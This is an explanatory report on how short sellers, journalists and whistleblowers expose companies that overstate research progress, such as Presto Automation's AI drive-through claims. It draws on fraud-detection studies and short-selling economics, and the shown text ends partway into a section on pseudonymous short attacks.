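# Short sellers, journalists and whistleblowers as detectors of overstated research progress

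## What overstated research progress is and who outside a company can expose it

A company overstates its research progress when its claims about whether a technology works, or how fast it is advancing, go beyond its own evidence. The overstatement may be fraud, recklessness or honest error. Auditors and regulators have formal duties to check what companies tell investors, but the person who exposes an overstatement is often a trader who profits if the share price falls, a reporter, or an employee who speaks out.

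Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant-technology company, told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its main AI product, Presto Voice, eliminated human order taking at fast-food drive-throughs. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements made to investors, found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that the product relied on workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere. The software turned the customer's speech into text, the workers read the text and entered the order, and the system then spoke a confirmation back to the customer. According to the SEC, a person had to step in on every order in the first version built on Presto's own software. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

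### False statements, staged demonstrations, forecasts and errors

Presto made a false claim about present capability. The facts that refuted it already existed at the time, and several executives knew them. A demonstration can also deceive without any false statement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's summary of the SEC's account, the truck maker Nikola showed a prototype that appeared to be driving down a road but was only rolling downhill.

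Optimistic forecasts are different because nothing yet exists to contradict them, and US law gives them a good deal of room. Tesla, the standard example, won dismissal of two shareholder suits without the courts having to decide whether its forecasts were any good. The first suit concerned its 2017 statements about building 5,000 cars a week, a goal that factory staff had told its chief executive, Elon Musk, was unreasonable. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in January 2021. As the law firm Davis Polk explains in *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the law protects aspirational targets if meaningful warnings accompany them, and disagreement inside the company does not by itself prove an intent to deceive. In the second suit, over Tesla's driver-assistance technology, the judge found most of the disputed statements to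 be protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). The Ninth Circuit upheld that dismissal too, as Perera (2025) reported in *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*.

Overstated progress can also be an honest error, where a company believes a result that later fails to hold up. Outsiders can find this very hard to tell from fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and could not separate deliberate deception from gross negligence or plain mistakes, because the cases settled before a verdict and companies almost never admitted wrongdoing. Evidence of what people inside the company knew usually settles the question. At Presto, an executive objected in January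 2023 that the company was quoting accuracy above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Although the SEC had that message, it brought its charge under Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which a company can breach through negligence alone.

To expose overstated research progress, someone outside the company only needs to show that the claim does not match the evidence.

### Why research claims are harder to check than sales figures

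A company's sales also appear in other people's records. In *Private Company Lies*, Pollman (2020) mentions NS8, a software start-up whose chief executive allegedly fabricated bank statements for years to inflate revenue from customers. The bank had the true figures throughout, and each customer had the true figures for its own purchases.

Claims about research seldom have a counterparty of that sort. Few people have the training to judge them, and some of those people work for the company. The company also keeps the test logs, failed runs and raw data to itself. An audit does not solve this problem, because it covers the financial statements, which do not include technical results such as a speech-recognition rate. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four large accounting firms, who described an audit as an attestation that the financial statements are accurate, based on information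 the company itself provides.

Companies can also define technical measures in ways outsiders don't know. Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, which most readers would take to mean that software had handled those orders alone. Inside the company, the phrase meant that no restaurant employee had stepped in, even if a worker abroad had. A drive-through customer could not have caught this, since the order arrived correctly either way.

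Outsiders can also mistake failure for delay. A company that misses its sales target has to report the miss at the end of the quarter, but it may describe a technology that does not work as nearly ready for years. *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, in Transport Topics, noted that Musk had promoted autonomous driving for more than a decade and had persuaded customers to pay thousands of dollars for a feature named Full Self-Driving. A sceptic who said in any one of those years that the technology was not ready may have been right and still had nothing to publish.

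### What employees, journalists and short sellers see, gain and risk

A detection channel is a way for the public to learn that research progress was overstated. Four such channels are short selling, journalism, whistleblowing and outside testing, in which independent people try the technology themselves.

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing to managers, an authority or the press. Employees are by far the best placed to detect it. Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing, and that employees learn of them through their jobs with little or no extra effort. In its summary of an earlier version of the study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), the National Bureau of Economic Research similarly concluded that information about fraud is so scattered that paying an official to look for it works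 badly.

Employees usually stand to gain little from speaking out. The main exception is the qui tam suit, a US lawsuit in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keeps part of the money recovered. The risks are large. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% alleged that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties significantly changed. That figure is based on the employees' own accounts and on a small group, as the study has only 27 employee cases, some of them anonymous. It may well understate the danger, because people who expected worse would have kept quiet.

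One case in the study shows how poorly the market pays for inside knowledge. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to short its shares but stopped when he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then took the information to a short seller, a plaintiffs' lawyer, a newspaper and the government. His only payment was a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

Journalists see less because they depend on documents and on people willing to talk, such as the employees of the blood-testing company Theranos who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. They are also rarely specialists in the technology. Their reward is reputation. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 others in similar posts at the same publications. Within a year, 18% of those who had exposed a fraud had been promoted, against 10% of the others, and none had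 been demoted, against 12%. Because the first group had only 17 people, the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Journalists risk losing access to companies, losing advertising and coming under direct pressure. When *Fortune* was preparing an early sceptical article on the energy company Enron, three executives flew to New York to persuade the magazine's editors that its reporter was wrong. Enron's chairman complained to the managing editor that the magazine was relying on a source who stood to profit if the share price fell. As the complaint suggests, the people who expose companies often draw on one another's work, and a short seller's research may reach the public under a journalist's name.

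Short sellers work from outside the company, searching financial reports and industry trends for claims that do not fit. They have the most direct reward of the three groups, a trading profit, but it creates an obvious conflict of interest because they gain when the share price falls, whether or not their accusation is true. Many prefer to stay hidden, since a company can cut them off from information or sue. Activist short sellers instead publish a report on the company after taking a short position.

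### How a short sale works

Short selling means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which pays if the price falls. The lender, often reached through a broker, charges a borrow fee, a yearly percentage of the shares' value. Take one share, a fee of 10% a year and a position held for six months:

- Sell the borrowed share: +100
- Buy a share back and return it: −60
- Pay the borrow fee: −5

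The short seller keeps 35. The fee here is based on the original price, but in practice it moves with the market. If the price had risen to 180, the same trade would have lost 85. The most a short seller can make on this share is 100 less the fee, but the possible loss has no limit, as the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* warns, because a price can in theory keep rising. The short seller must also pay the lender any dividend that falls due before the share is returned.

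A short seller pays the borrowing fee for as long as the bet stays open. In this example, a fall of 40 covers four years of borrowing at 10% a year, but less than ten months at 50%. A short seller who is right about a technology but bets too early can therefore lose money, and short sellers are more likely to bet too early when a company describes failure as delay.

Other traders can track bets against a company through short interest, the number of its shares currently sold short. Analysts usually express this as a percentage of the shares available to trade. Most short sales are legal, but using them to manipulate a stock's price is illegal. The SEC gives the example of pushing a price down to induce other investors to buy or sell.

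### Listed and privately held companies

Short selling requires shares that anyone can borrow and sell, and a privately held company's shares do not trade on a public exchange. Among large AI developers, SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing on safety grounds, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

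Listed companies must make regular public disclosures, their share price is visible, and many outsiders have reasons to read their filings. Private companies have to disclose much less. Pollman explains that when they sell shares only to wealthy or professional investors, US law sets no specific list of things they must disclose, and a company in demand can choose its investors and limit what it tells them. Private shares do trade, and Nasdaq Private Market alone handled $12 billion of these trades in 2018. But many companies restrict by contract who may sell shares and to whom, which leaves few for short sellers to borrow.

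Pollman's account of the office-rental company WeWork shows how much the difference can matter, although the dispute there was over finances and governance, not technology. In 2016 WeWork sued a former employee who had given reporters an internal document showing that it was well short of its financial goals. Its private valuation still later reached $47 billion. When the company published its accounts in 2019 to prepare for a listing, the valuation fell by 70% almost immediately.

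### What Rule 10b-5 forbids

The main US rule against deceiving buyers or sellers of securities is Rule 10b-5, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948). It forbids schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and omissions that make a statement misleading, "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". This covers a start-up selling shares to a handful of funds as well as a listed company. Because the rule binds "any person", it also covers a short seller who publishes a false report.

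The rule does not require a company to volunteer bad news. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the part of the rule on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. A laboratory that never mentions a stalled project is therefore legally safer than one that reports the project's best result and leaves out the rest. Investors who sue must also prove that the defendant had a wrongful state of mind, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss.

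The rules for listed and private companies differ more in enforcement than in wording. Shareholders of listed companies can bring class actions. Pollman found that the private market lacks them, because prices are opaque and investors have often received different information, so enforcement there falls mostly to the authorities. In February 2025 the SEC set up a unit for fraud involving emerging technologies, according to Nisli's (2026) essay on "AI-washing", the practice of raising money on AI that may not exist. The SEC does pursue small unlisted firms. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), it announced settled charges against a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. The alleged misstatements concerned projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, which are all easier to check than whether a model works.

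### Hidden time, investigation time and confirmation time

How quickly a channel works depends on where the clock starts and stops. Three intervals date the case histories in later sections:

- Hidden time runs from the first false claim to its public exposure.
- Investigation time runs from a detector's first lead to publication.
- Confirmation time runs from publication to an official finding, settlement, conviction or admission.

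When the detector's report is also the first exposure, the investigation time is the last part of the hidden time. A long hidden time with a short investigation time means that nobody was looking, or that nobody with a lead came forward. During a long confirmation time, investors and customers have to decide whether to believe the company or its accuser without an official answer.

The Presto case shows how the measures work and where they are imprecise. Presto made the first of the five filings on October 21, 2022. It explained its reliance on human workers in filings between October and December 2023, after it had learned of the SEC's investigation. Reporters got the story from those later filings, and Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* compared the company's new figure, human help with 70% of orders, with its earlier claim that more than 95% needed none. Counted from the October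 2022 filing, the hidden time was 12 to 14 months. It was about two years if counted from November 2021, when Presto began presenting another firm's speech software as its own. The SEC issued its order on January 14, 2025, so the confirmation time was 13 to 15 months. The investigation time is unknown because the order gives no date for the SEC's first lead.

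## Who reveals corporate fraud, and how much is never revealed

The SEC was investigating Presto before reporters published the story, which is unusual for a large American company. Dyck and colleagues identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds and credited the SEC with only ten. Employees, journalists and short sellers each exposed at least twice as many.

Those counts cover only the frauds that came to light. In a later study, the same three researchers estimated that about two-thirds never do.

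### From 2,171 lawsuits to 216 cases

The researchers began with 2,171 shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2004. They reasoned that a list of lawsuits would miss few important frauds, because specialist law firms sue almost automatically when a share price drops. The bigger danger was including suits without merit, so they narrowed the list in three steps:

- They kept only US companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases.
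- They dropped suits that courts had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million, and suits in which the company's managers were not the alleged wrongdoers. This left 230.
- They read the remaining cases and removed those where a company had made an optimistic statement without any way of knowing that things would turn out badly. This left 216.

The last step took out only 14 cases, but it means that the sample leaves out honest forecasts that went wrong.

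To find the first revealer, the researchers read about 800 news articles per case. They looked for whoever had set events in motion, who was often not the person the press later called the whistleblower. At Enron, for example, the press called Sherron Watkins, an executive, the whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*. A law student and at least one of the researchers classified each case separately, and a year later the researchers classified them all again without looking at the first answers. They also checked their dates against share prices, which fell by an average of 20% in the two days around each date. This suggests that they had usually found when the news reached investors.

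Most short sellers hide their involvement, so detecting them required a different method. The researchers compared average short interest in the three months before a fraud came to light with its level over the previous year. If it had risen by more than three standard deviations, they credited the case to a short seller, even if someone else had seemed to reveal it.

This rule raised the number of short-seller cases from 5 to 22. Ten of the 17 extra cases had originally been credited to the company itself, three to analysts, two to journalists and two to clients or competitors. The rule is generous to short sellers, because a burst of short selling shows that some traders expected bad news, but they may have picked up a rumour and told nobody.

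### Who came first

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the fraud, usually around a change of management or a financial crisis. The percentages people quote from the study are shares of the other 152 cases. The last column of the table gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

| First revealer | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
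| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Auditors and the SEC, the two groups with a formal duty to look for fraud, together account for 17% of the cases, the same as employees alone. Banks do not appear. The order of the top five means little, since only six cases separate the first from the fifth. The figures also changed between drafts. In a 2007 version, Dyck and colleagues gave employees 19%, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%.

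Industry regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration employ specialists who can judge technical claims. They often come across fraud while using their powers for another purpose. Many technologies, unlike drugs and aircraft, have no such regulator.

The media's share almost doubles when the cases are weighted by size. Enron ($7.4 billion) and the services company Cendant ($9.7 billion) alone do not explain the increase, because the researchers capped the largest penalties. Journalists gain most from exposing famous companies and choose their targets accordingly. Half of the 20 media cases came from *The Wall Street Journal* or *The New York Times*. Four came from trade publications covering chemicals, electricity, radio and cancer research, whose writers know their field much better than general business reporters do.

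The ranking also depends on the country. *Who detects corporate fraud under the thriving of the new media?* (Sun, Sun and Wu, 2021) studied frauds at Chinese listed companies from 2006 to 2015 and found that the media were the most important external detector. Analysts and short sellers seldom exposed a fraud, although companies with abnormal short selling were more likely to be exposed by someone.

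### Access to information and the reward for using it

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by how hard it is for each group to learn of a fraud and what each gains by revealing it. Employees, analysts and industry regulators pick up much of what they need during their normal work, while short sellers and lawyers have to search for it.

The researchers tested this with a statistical model that treats the ten groups in the table as candidates to reveal each fraud and estimates which characteristics make a group more likely to do so first. A financial reward raised the probability by 23 percentage points and a possible career benefit by 11.5 points, while a lack of inside access lowered it by 15 points. When the researchers weighted the cases by size, the effect of access was no longer distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the difficulty of gathering information helps keep ordinary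 frauds hidden but not the largest ones, where the potential reward justifies the effort.

The estimate for financial rewards is weaker than it looks. The model counts only short sellers and health-care employees as having such a reward, and 17 of their 29 cases come from the generous rule about short interest.

Comparing industries gives better evidence. Health-care companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees can more often earn a reward through a qui tam suit. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 frauds in health care (41%) and 19 of the 135 elsewhere (14%).

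The researchers considered three other explanations:

- Rewards might simply attract baseless accusations. But the filters removed 13 of 30 health-care suits, compared with 272 of 471 in other industries, so weak cases were if anything less common.
- Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing. But working in a regulated industry made no measurable difference.
- Health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees can see what executives do. Flatter companies did have more employee whistleblowers, but the health-care effect remained after the researchers allowed for this.

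The result still rests on seven cases, but it fits the career damage that most named whistleblowers reported. In 10 of the 27 employee cases, the employees stayed anonymous. George Galatis, an engineer who exposed problems at the power company Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* and received a settlement, but his co-workers shunned him. He later said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't." Jim Alderson won $70 million in a qui tam suit involving the hospital company Quorum, but he lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years.

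Auditors have a similar problem. Of the 16 who exposed a fraud, half lost the client within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors when another outsider exposed the fraud.

Legal protection for employees seems to have done little in its first years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at listed companies from dismissal and tightened the rules for auditors. Auditors' share of externally revealed frauds then rose from 6% to 24%, while employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Only 38 cases came after the law, and several other reforms arrived at about the same time, so researchers can't isolate the effect of any single rule. The researchers suggest that protecting someone's current job is little help if colleagues ostracise them, promotion becomes unlikely or the company goes bankrupt.

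### Original reporting and repeated allegations

A newspaper can be the first to tell the public about a fraud without having discovered it. In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, Miller (2006) studied press coverage of 263 accounting frauds that the SEC had acted on between 1987 and 2002, and separated articles based on a reporter's own investigation from those that repeated what analysts, auditors or lawsuits had already alleged.

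In 75 of these cases (29%), the press alleged wrongdoing before the company or the SEC announced anything, according to *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), an account of Miller's study in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). In most of the 75, journalists were passing on an analyst's research or reporting on a court case. Journalists' own investigations, based largely on non-public sources, accounted for just over 10% of all the cases. Dyck and colleagues found a similar share for the media, 13%, and they too credited a journalist only if the article named nobody else as its source.

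Share prices fell by 12.6% on average when an article contained new information, but hardly moved when it repeated old allegations.

One of the original investigations began when Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the *San Francisco Chronicle*, saw an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices and called the number. The seller was a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while publicly reporting strong performance. Greenberg wrote five of the 75 articles and was the only reporter in the study with more than one. Original investigation of companies therefore depended on a few people who were unusually inclined to check.

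Miller also found that the press favoured companies and frauds that would interest many readers and were cheap to investigate. A technical overstatement at a little-known company would interest few readers and be expensive to investigate.

CJR pointed out two problems with the figures. An SEC official had said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press, so the official cases may partly reflect what journalists had already found. The study also did not count journalists' false accusations, so it gives no basis for judging how far to trust a new one.

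*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined listed companies' facilities after a nearby local newspaper closed, so it did not need to identify who first revealed each case of misconduct. Violations at these facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, and local economic conditions did not explain the change. This suggests that newspapers also prevent some misconduct, which a list of exposed frauds cannot show. However, the study covers violations at local plants and offices, not claims made to investors.

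### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen uncovered

A study of exposed frauds can show who exposed them, but not how many remain hidden. If employees reveal 17% of the frauds exposed by employees and outsiders, they might be revealing most of the frauds they could see or almost none. To find out which, researchers need a group of companies in which nearly all the fraud was exposed.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen. Andersen was Enron's auditor and audited about a fifth of large US listed companies in 2001. When the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, its other clients all had to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar fraud.

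The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies could not have foreseen Andersen's collapse when they started these frauds, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that fraud was equally common in both groups, and the second is that all the fraud at former Andersen clients came out. Then:

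- Share of former Andersen clients caught = share committing fraud × 1
- Share of other companies caught = share committing fraud × normal detection rate

Dividing the second line by the first removes the unknown share committing fraud:

- Normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

Suppose 9% of the companies in each group were committing fraud. Among the former Andersen clients, all 9% would be exposed. If only 3% of the other companies were exposed, the normal detection rate would be 3 ÷ 9, or one third.

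The actual ratio depended on the kind of misconduct:

| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All alleged securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 59 | 52% |

The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures, because a new auditor is most likely to find those kinds of misconduct.

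They then used this rate to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large listed companies were engaged in an alleged securities fraud that was later revealed. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%.

### How well the two assumptions hold

Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption, which may seem doubtful because Andersen had failed to stop Enron. They compared the two groups on eight measures of actual or likely fraud for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the main comparison for frauds that came to light between 2004 and 2006, when the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference between the groups. This second test also answers the objection that the scrutiny only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway.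 If that were true, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find in the later period.

Andersen also had more clients in some industries than in others, so the researchers recalculated the detection rates, leaving out each of seven industries in turn. The rate for corrected accounts stayed between 31% and 37%. The rate for frauds exposed by auditors doubled to 59% without communications and transport companies, which is not surprising for a measure based on 21 cases. The one-third figure therefore applies mainly to corrected accounts.

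The second assumption is almost certainly false, because even determined auditors miss some fraud. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is lower than one third and fraud is more common than 10%. The general alarm after Enron probably exposed more fraud at the other companies too, which would also make normal detection look better than it was.

The step from one third to 10% is also open to question because it applies a detection rate for accounting problems to all securities fraud, including matters that no auditor would check. About 35% of the securities frauds in the earlier lawsuit study involved a failure to disclose some other legal violation, such as price-fixing by the auction house Sotheby's. If the researchers had used the 47% rate measured directly for all securities fraud, they would have estimated that 7% of companies commit it. They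 prefer 10% because new auditors would also have missed cases like Sotheby's among the former Andersen clients, which makes the 47% rate too high.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the share of all frauds that each group is the first to reveal. Employees were the first to reveal 26 of the 216 exposed frauds, or 12%. If only a third of all frauds come out, employees are the first to reveal about 4% of the total, and short sellers and journalists about 3% each.

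### Other estimates of hidden fraud

Other researchers have reached very different figures, partly because they count different things. In *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Koski and colleagues (2020) used a model based on past enforcement cases to estimate that 22.3% of listed companies misrepresent their finances in an average year in ways that regulators could punish. In another version of that work, *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues calculated that regulators eventually punish only 3.5% of the companies that begin such misrepresentation. This rate is far below one third but does not contradict it, because many frauds become public without any penalty from a regulator.

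Dyck and colleagues also cite a survey in which 169 chief financial officers estimated that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Their own estimate of 10% is at the low end of the published estimates, as expected for a lower bound.

*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026), a statistical study of 550 firms, gives a much lower estimate of the undetected share of fraudulent firms, about 14%, with a 90% interval from 3% to 28%. But its model assumes that the recorded frauds are a random sample of all frauds. Miller found that journalists prefer certain companies and certain frauds, which is a reason to doubt this assumption for frauds that the press exposes. The Andersen comparison does not need the assumption, so it is the better guide for large listed companies.

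### How far the figures apply to research claims

Most of this evidence concerns accounts. Of the 216 cases in the lawsuit study, 132 involved a correction to the accounts or a similar accounting problem. Audits do not cover technical results, so Andersen's collapse provides little evidence of how much overstated research progress was hidden among its former clients. Research claims are harder to check than accounts, so the detection rate for overstated ones could well be lower than one third, but nobody has measured it.

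The explanation based on access and reward probably carries over better than the percentages do. If the proof is in test logs rather than accounts, employees have an even greater advantage over outsiders, and auditors lose most of theirs. The exception for very large frauds may carry over too, since a journalist or short seller can justify spending months on a famous company's technology.

Crediting each discovery to whoever revealed it first also hides how much detectors rely on one another. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists they credited, so the 17% credited to employees is probably too low. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,099 SEC enforcement cases and described the exposure of misconduct as a complex sequence of events, not a single revelation. Employees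 can also matter long after the first accusation. *When Employees Speak Up*, a study of confidential witnesses in shareholder lawsuits, argues that their testimony is most valuable when the public has only vague warning signs, such as bets by short sellers, and few specific facts. This is often the case with an overstated technology, when outsiders suspect that it does not work but only an insider can show them the failed tests.

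The lawsuit study also left out every company with less than $750 million in assets, which excludes most start-ups. When Dyck and colleagues repeated the Andersen comparison for smaller listed companies, the detection rate for securities fraud was 29%, compared with 47% for large ones. They attribute the gap mainly to lawyers, who have less reason to sue a company that cannot pay much.

Neither study includes privately held companies, and investors can learn less from a clean record at these companies. *No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026) describes a commercial database of business misconduct in which about 67% of the companies and other entities have had no recorded incident since 2007. Some of them may have behaved well, but small and private firms also receive less scrutiny, so the database does not show whether a firm with no incidents behaved well or was not examined.

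## What market studies show about short sellers

Short sellers pay for their own research, so they pursue a suspicion only if they expect the trading profit to exceed the cost. That cost grows every month until other investors agree with them.

### The short seller's calculation

Suppose a short seller suspects that a company's technology does not work and sells $10 million of borrowed shares. The price has a 60% chance of falling 40%, for a gain of $4 million, and a 40% chance of rising 30%, for a loss of $3 million. The price takes four months to move, and the fee for borrowing the shares is 20% a year.

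- Expected trading gain: 0.6 × $4 million − 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million
- Borrow fee: $10 million × 20% × 4/12 = $0.67 million
- Research and legal costs: $0.5 million
- Expected profit: about $33,000

This is a poor reward for a 40% chance of losing more than $4 million. Small changes in the fee or the timing remove it altogether:

| Borrow fee | Time until the price moves | Expected profit |
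|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 month | $533,000 |
| 20% | 4 months | $33,000 |
| 21% | 4 months | 0 |
| 50% | 4 months | −$967,000 |
| 20% | 12 months | −$1.3 million |

At a 20% fee, each extra month costs $167,000, so a delay of just over six days uses up the profit. A company that can keep describing a failure as a delay for a year is therefore a bad target, even for a short seller who is probably right.

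The fee also determines how sure the short seller has to be. The bet breaks even at just under a 60% chance of a fall when the fee is 20%, and at about a 74% chance when the fee is 50%. High fees therefore keep short sellers from pursuing some well-founded suspicions, but they also make the accusations that do get published more informative. *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that outsiders can judge the quality of an activist's information partly from the size of the short position and the cost and risk of holding it.

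The size of the bet also matters, because research costs about the same for a small bet as for a large one. In the first example, a $20 million bet would have an expected profit of $567,000, while a $5 million bet would have an expected loss of $233,000.

### Short interest before misconduct becomes public

Most short sellers never publish anything, but their trades show up in short interest. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) measured abnormal short interest in companies that had misrepresented their financial statements. Abnormal short interest is the amount above the level expected for a similar company. It rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and more so when the misconduct was severe.

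Misconduct also came to light faster at companies with more short selling. Until then, short selling kept the share price from being inflated as much, so people who bought shares during the fraud overpaid by less.

Karpoff and Lou studied companies that had misrepresented their accounts and found that short sellers often suspected them early, with short interest rising over the 19 months before the misrepresentation became public. Their result doesn't show how many honest companies attracted the same suspicion, so someone who sees short interest rising at a technology company can't use it to calculate the probability of fraud.

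Short selling could be linked to faster discovery because short sellers pick companies that are already about to be caught. An SEC pilot programme helps to separate the two explanations, because it made short selling easier for a randomly chosen group of companies, regardless of what short sellers suspected. HKUST Business School (2017), summarising a study of the pilot, reported that easier short selling increased the detection of misconduct. The companies in the pilot also manipulated their earnings less. As the researchers added frauds that began after the pilot started, the pilot companies' chances of being caught converged with those of the other companies, as one would expect if managers in the pilot group had become more careful.

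The experiment is better evidence that short selling causes detection, but it also concerns earnings and accounts. Managers who expect scrutiny can stop inflating earnings or describe a technology more cautiously, but they can't make the technology work.

### Why some short sellers publish

A small fund may be unable to hold a short position until other investors learn what it already knows. It pays a fee to borrow the shares, and if enthusiastic buyers push the price up first, it may be forced to close the position at a loss.

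*How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) stud

ies 124 US campaigns between 2006 and 2011 in which short sellers dealt with this problem by publishing their research. Publication persuades existing shareholders to sell, and their selling moves the price far more than a small fund could. In the first example above, shortening the wait from four months to one would raise the expected profit from $33,000 to $533,000.

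Ljungqvist and Qian found signs that investors read the reports and acted on them. Views of the companies' SEC filings jumped, trading increased and existing shareholders sold. The companies lost $14.8 billion in market value in total, about $119 million per campaign. The researchers concluded that negative information can reach share prices even when there are extreme obstacles to short selling.

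### What happened after 351 activist reports

A later study, *Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021), followed the companies for longer. It covered 351 reports on US-listed companies, published by 25 short sellers between 1996 and 2018. It included only short sellers who had published more than one report and had disclosed their positions. Reports rose from an average of 2.5 a year before 2010 to 35 a year afterwards.

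After allowing for general market movements, the average share price fell by 4% in the three days around publication, by 17% within about three months and by 34% within a year. Most of the decline therefore came after the first few days, and prices did not recover on average. But results varied widely between short sellers. For three of the 25, the targets' share prices rose on average over the first three months. One of these average rises was 249%, though that short seller had published only three reports.

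Companies responded publicly to 31% of the reports, usually with a denial. Share prices had fallen by an average of 14% around publication at the companies that responded and had not moved at those that stayed silent. This suggests that managers mostly ignore reports that investors ignore. None of the companies admitted outright that the short seller was right. Brendel and Ryans knew of one such case outside their sample. Immediately after a 2014 report by Gotham City Research, the chief executive of the Spanish Wi-Fi company Gowex confessed to falsifying its accounts.

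The next table shows what eventually happened to the companies, including those that denied the allegations and those that hired outside lawyers to investigate.

| Outcome | All reports | After a denial | After an internal investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC accounting enforcement | 6% | 3% | 29% |
| Removal from the stock exchange | 25% | 26% | 50% |
| Takeover by another company | 18% | 22% | 7% |
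| None of these | 51% | 49% | 14% |

Companies that issued a denial fared about as well as the rest. Those that started an internal investigation fared much worse, but there were only about 14 of them, so the 29% in the last column represents about four companies.

Neither the 6% nor the 51% in the table is an error rate for short sellers. They alleged securities fraud in 54% of their reports. Even if every SEC case followed one of those allegations, the SEC took action on only about 11% of them (6 ÷ 54). But regulators punish very few of the companies that misrepresent their finances, as the estimate by Alawadhi and colleagues showed, so an allegation can be true without leading to a case. Removal from an exchange is also a poor test, because it happens to companies that nobody has accused. In the month after a report, 3% of the targets lost their listing, compared with between 1% and 2%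 of similar companies. The remaining 51% includes companies that were innocent, companies that escaped punishment and companies whose shares were merely too expensive, which is not an offence.

### Price reversals after pseudonymous attacks

The best-known evidence against short sellers comes from *Short and Distort* (2020), by Mitts, a law professor at Columbia University. The paper uses articles from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis. It compares 1,720 negative articles published under invented names with articles by identifiable authors about similar companies. All the companies were worth at least $2 billion.

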